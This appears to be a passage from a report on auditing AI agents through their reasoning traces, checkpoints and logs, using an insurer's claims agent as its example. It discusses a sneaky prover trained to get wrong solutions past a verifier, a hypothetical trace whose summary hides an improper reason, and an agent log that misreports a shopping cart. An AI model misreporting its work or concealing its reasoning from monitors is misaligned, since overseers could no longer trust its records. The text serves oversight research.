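An auditor who wants more than the verdicts has to read the trace, which people may struggle to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a weaker model, the verifier, could check. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it accepted, and they trained the verifier to tell the two apart. The helpful prover's solutions also became easier for people to judge in limited time. However, they found a tension between accuracy and legibility, so a developer who wants solutions that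 people can check may have to accept somewhat fewer right answers. The method also depends on problems with known answers, which an insurer rarely has for a disputed exclusion.

More recent models pose a different problem for readers, because the wording of their reasoning can be hard to understand. Davies and Bearman cite Schoen and colleagues, who saw frontier models depart from standard English and use words in ways unnatural to a human reader. If a supplier provides a plain-language interpretation of such a passage, the insurer should store the original beside it, because the interpretation is a further claim that somebody may need to check. Google DeepMind, however, describes the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon model as legible and informative, although harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

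The layout of readable reasoning also affects how well people check it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. They used only problems the model had solved correctly in every format, and planted a single error in some of the traces. The results for four of the formats were as follows.

| Format | Preferred by | Faulty step found | False alarms on correct traces |
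|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

People slightly preferred the format with a plan, but they found far more of the errors in a plain chain of thought. The false-alarm rates are less certain. Each person judged one problem in this part of the study, so there were at most 50 judgements per format. If half of those were on correct traces, the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% is about three answers. The traces were also short, at fewer than four steps on average, so the ranking of formats may not hold for a long agent run.

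Lim and colleagues also asked participants which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two auditors reading the same trace could therefore easily disagree about where the agent made its decision. This is a good reason for the record to name the claim that each check tested, so that readers don't have to identify it themselves.

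### Whether checking in steps improves people's judgement

No controlled study seems to have tested directly whether a series of intermediate verdicts makes people better at judging a model's decision. The closest evidence is about speed, from *When Should Users Check?* (2025), in which people confirmed an agent's work at intermediate points or only at the end. They took 229 seconds on average with intermediate confirmation and 265 with a single confirmation at the end. With intermediate confirmation, they spent more time confirming, but 17% less diagnosing errors and 22% less redoing work. It saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but took 4.5% longer when the error came late. The timings fit the rollback formula, but they don't show that people accepted fewer wrong results.

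*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that measured accuracy, with 12 people in each. Participants used an agent that browses the web and lists its steps, with summaries in between. With the ordinary display, people found the trace long and repetitive and missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

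The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had twelve participants, too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but anyone designing a tidy audit screen still has reason to worry about the rise in misplaced confidence. Participants who accepted wrong answers often defended them by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also want displays to show what the agent looked for and didn't find, which is the purpose of the "evidence missing" field in the insurer's record.

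People seem to rely more on evidence than on explanations when they can easily reach both. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues in which each claim came with two passages that participants could click to open. In that study, 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three never opened any. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), retrieved passages and model explanations both helped people check answers faster without lowering their overall accuracy, but with the explanations, people relied more on answers that combined several pieces of information. An auditor's screen should therefore open on the policy wording and the plumber's report, with the agent's reasoning one click away.

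### Reviewers who adopt the agent's account

An agent usually submits its work with its own explanation of it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), the Oxford and SaferAI analysis discussed earlier, calls the resulting danger "rationale-anchored review". A person who reads the explanation before or alongside the code tends to confirm that the code does what the agent intended, without independently judging whether it should. The paper argues that this happens to careful reviewers as well as hurried ones, but it includes no observations of reviewers, so it can't show how strong the effect is.

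Experiments on related questions make it plausible that a record can convince people even when it is wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether or not it was right. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' sessions, an agent had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart and also added side dishes. Its log listed three items, and the participant believed it, although the cart held only two. The log recorded what the agent had reported, and nobody had compared it with the cart. For the same reason, an insurer's record of a payment should come from the bank's confirmation, not from the agent's message that it has paid.

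The insurer could ask reviewers to write down their own finding from the documents before they see the agent's, but this may not be enough. *Justified or Just Convincing?* reports that measures forcing people to think first have reduced overreliance on AI without making people better at telling when to rely on it. Reviewers might reject more of the agent's findings, including correct ones. The insurer can test this by giving the same dummy claims, some with planted errors, to two groups of reviewers and showing only one group the agent's explanation first.

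The agent's account of one claim can also affect later claims. Carlucci and colleagues describe how code, tests and documents written by an agent accumulate until reviewers judge what is normal by them. If the insurer's staff and its agent both use closed claims as precedents, a mistaken reading of "gradual deterioration" will look more correct each time the agent repeats it. The archive should therefore mark which findings a person reached independently.

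### What outsiders can see

The insurer can record only what its supplier releases. If it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it can store the full chain of thought. Suppliers of closed models usually release less. In 2025, the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google typically returned a summary of the reasoning, along with an encrypted or signed block that the customer's software could pass back to the model but the customer couldn't read. Keeping the block may help to show later that nobody has altered it, but the auditor can't read it either.

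Keeping only a summary of the model's reasoning limits an audit in two ways. Suppose the raw trace at step 9 reads "the corrosion might count as deterioration, but the handler wants this closed", and the summary reads "checked the exclusions; none applies". The summary is accurate but omits the doubt and the improper reason. The auditor also can't run tests that cut or edit the reasoning and then let the model continue, because she doesn't have the original text. She can still change the documents and run the agent again.

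Suppliers have reason to withhold raw reasoning, because competitors could use it to train their own models and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), published by an industry body, declines to recommend publishing raw reasoning, adding that public scrutiny would pressure developers to make it look presentable instead of candid.

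These objections don't rule out confidential access for a few outsiders, and Davies and Bearman list some precedents. In a pilot assessment by METR, developers shared internal models and their raw chains of thought under agreed terms. Google DeepMind has said it may give evaluators raw traces when a specific assurance objective justifies it. Anthropic would generally try to share information about a model's architecture with outside evaluators if it is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns of leaks. These arrangements are for people who assess a model as a whole, and they wouldn't give the insurer's auditor the reasoning behind one claim.

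Carlucci and colleagues propose a similar division for records of how oversight works in practice. The public would get totals or redacted figures, and a designated auditor would get the full data in confidence. The figures could include the time from an alert to an intervention, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to permissions. The published figures matter because a company can keep complete records of its reviews even when reviewers don't have time to do them properly.

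Outsiders also depend on the honesty of whoever keeps the record. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI models in use and finds that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. But these 15 are ready only if the company running the model cooperates, and one threat the paper considers is a company that lies about which model it has deployed. The insurer could make its records harder to falsify by depositing their fingerprints with a third party each day. That would expose later changes, but not an entry that was false from the start.

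### Five indicators that developers could publish

Davies and Bearman have proposed giving outsiders regular figures on whether chain-of-thought monitoring still works. Their proposal, which they updated in November 2026, assigns an indicator to each of the five conditions set out in the first section. They also examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already disclose, and gave all three the same marks.

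| Condition | Indicator | What the developer would disclose | Current disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chain of thought exists and complex reasoning needs it | Access and architecture | Raw traces and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders | Partial |
| People can read it | Naturalness | Average legibility on a scale from 0 to 4, by type of task | Partial |
| It reflects the computation | Faithfulness | Results of several kinds of test, before and after the later stages of training | Partial |
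| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | Detection | Share of harmful behaviour that evades the monitor | Partial |
| Reading it adds something to watching the actions | Uplift | The monitor's results with actions only, reasoning only, and both | Full |

They chose these from 21 candidates, scoring each from 1 to 5 on how informative it would be, whether a method exists, whether outsiders could verify the result, and how easily and willingly developers would report it. One author assigned the scores and another reviewed them, with advice from about ten researchers, so the exact ranking is not very reliable. Davies and Bearman conclude that the full set is feasible because at least one developer has reported each indicator. That is a generous reading of their table, because for four of the five indicators, no developer has disclosed more than part of the information.

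The proposal lets each developer choose its test, so that methods can improve and developers have no single score to aim for. As a result, two companies' figures may not be comparable, which is already a problem with today's disclosures. Publishing the figures also doesn't stop monitorability from falling. OpenAI reported the decline in GPT-6 Astra, drew much criticism, and released the model anyway.

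These figures would help the insurer choose a supplier and decide how much to rely on a monitor. But they are averages over many tests, so the auditor could not tell from even a high faithfulness score whether the agent's reasoning about this policyholder's furniture was faithful.

### Legal duties and missing methods

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people monitor a system in use and identify situations where it may present a risk. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

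Neither Article 12 nor Article 14 mentions chains of thought or intermediate checks. A log of inputs, tool calls and results might satisfy Article 12 without showing an auditor how the model reasoned at step 9. Article 14 comes closer to what the auditor needs, because a person can hardly interpret an output correctly without the evidence behind it.

These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not settling household claims, so the insurer in the example probably falls outside both articles. It would still be sensible for the insurer to follow them, since its policyholders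 can complain or sue under other laws.

A company that wants to go beyond the legal minimum will find little technical guidance. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe the gaps in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4). They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with about 200 outside experts, as well as staff from more than ten federal agencies. They found no trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. Practitioners were often unsure what to measure and what to do after detecting an anomaly. Logs were spread across different systems, and people outside the developer could see little of a model's reasoning. The report collects opinions and doesn't measure how common each problem is, but it shows that the insurer can't simply copy an accepted format for its records.

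Srikumar and Nguyen want the industry to agree on a shared format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and which data it accessed. This would make it much easier to reconstruct what an agent did. To help someone contest a decision, the format would also need fields for the claim each check tested, the verdict and any override.

### What to keep, and for how long

Srikumar and Nguyen also argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call quickly becomes too expensive, and that companies should log selectively and watch risky uses more closely. Storing text is cheap at the insurer's scale. If the agent writes 20,000 tokens per claim, or about 80 kilobytes, raw traces for 1,000 claims a day take up about 29 gigabytes a year. Logging each model call in full takes much more space, because every call repeats the documents and the earlier text. With 16 calls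 per claim and an average input of 40,000 tokens per call, a year of logs would take up about 930 gigabytes. The insurer can avoid most of this by storing each document once and referring to it by its fingerprint. Protecting the archive and paying people to read it cost more than storage.

Privacy is the stronger argument for deleting data. A raw trace may contain medical details from a letter, or a passing guess that the policyholder is lying. Removing names may not make it anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity can be enough to identify a user, and any neighbour would recognise this household from a burst pipe on 14 April and a €6,200 floor. Rao and colleagues also note that companies may be legally barred from sharing logs that contain personal data without consent, which can prevent an outside auditor from seeing the evidence.

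But complaints can arrive late. The AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. An insurer that deleted everything after six months would have no record when this policyholder complained two months later. The following periods are an example, which the insurer would have to adapt to its own country's complaint and data protection rules.

| Material | Keep for | Reason |
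|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint records and the documents they refer to | As long as anyone can challenge the claim | They are enough to decide the claim again |
| Raw traces of claims with a dispute, an override or an alarm | The same period | The auditor may need to look for an improper reason |
| Raw traces of a random 5% of other claims | The same period | Policyholders who receive too much rarely complain |
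| All other raw traces | One year | Covers most complaints and limits the exposure of private details |

When the software deletes a trace, it should record the date and the rule it applied, so that an auditor can tell a routine deletion from a suspicious gap. Claims handlers can work from the checkpoint records and the documents, so the insurer should let only auditors open the raw traces and log each time one does.
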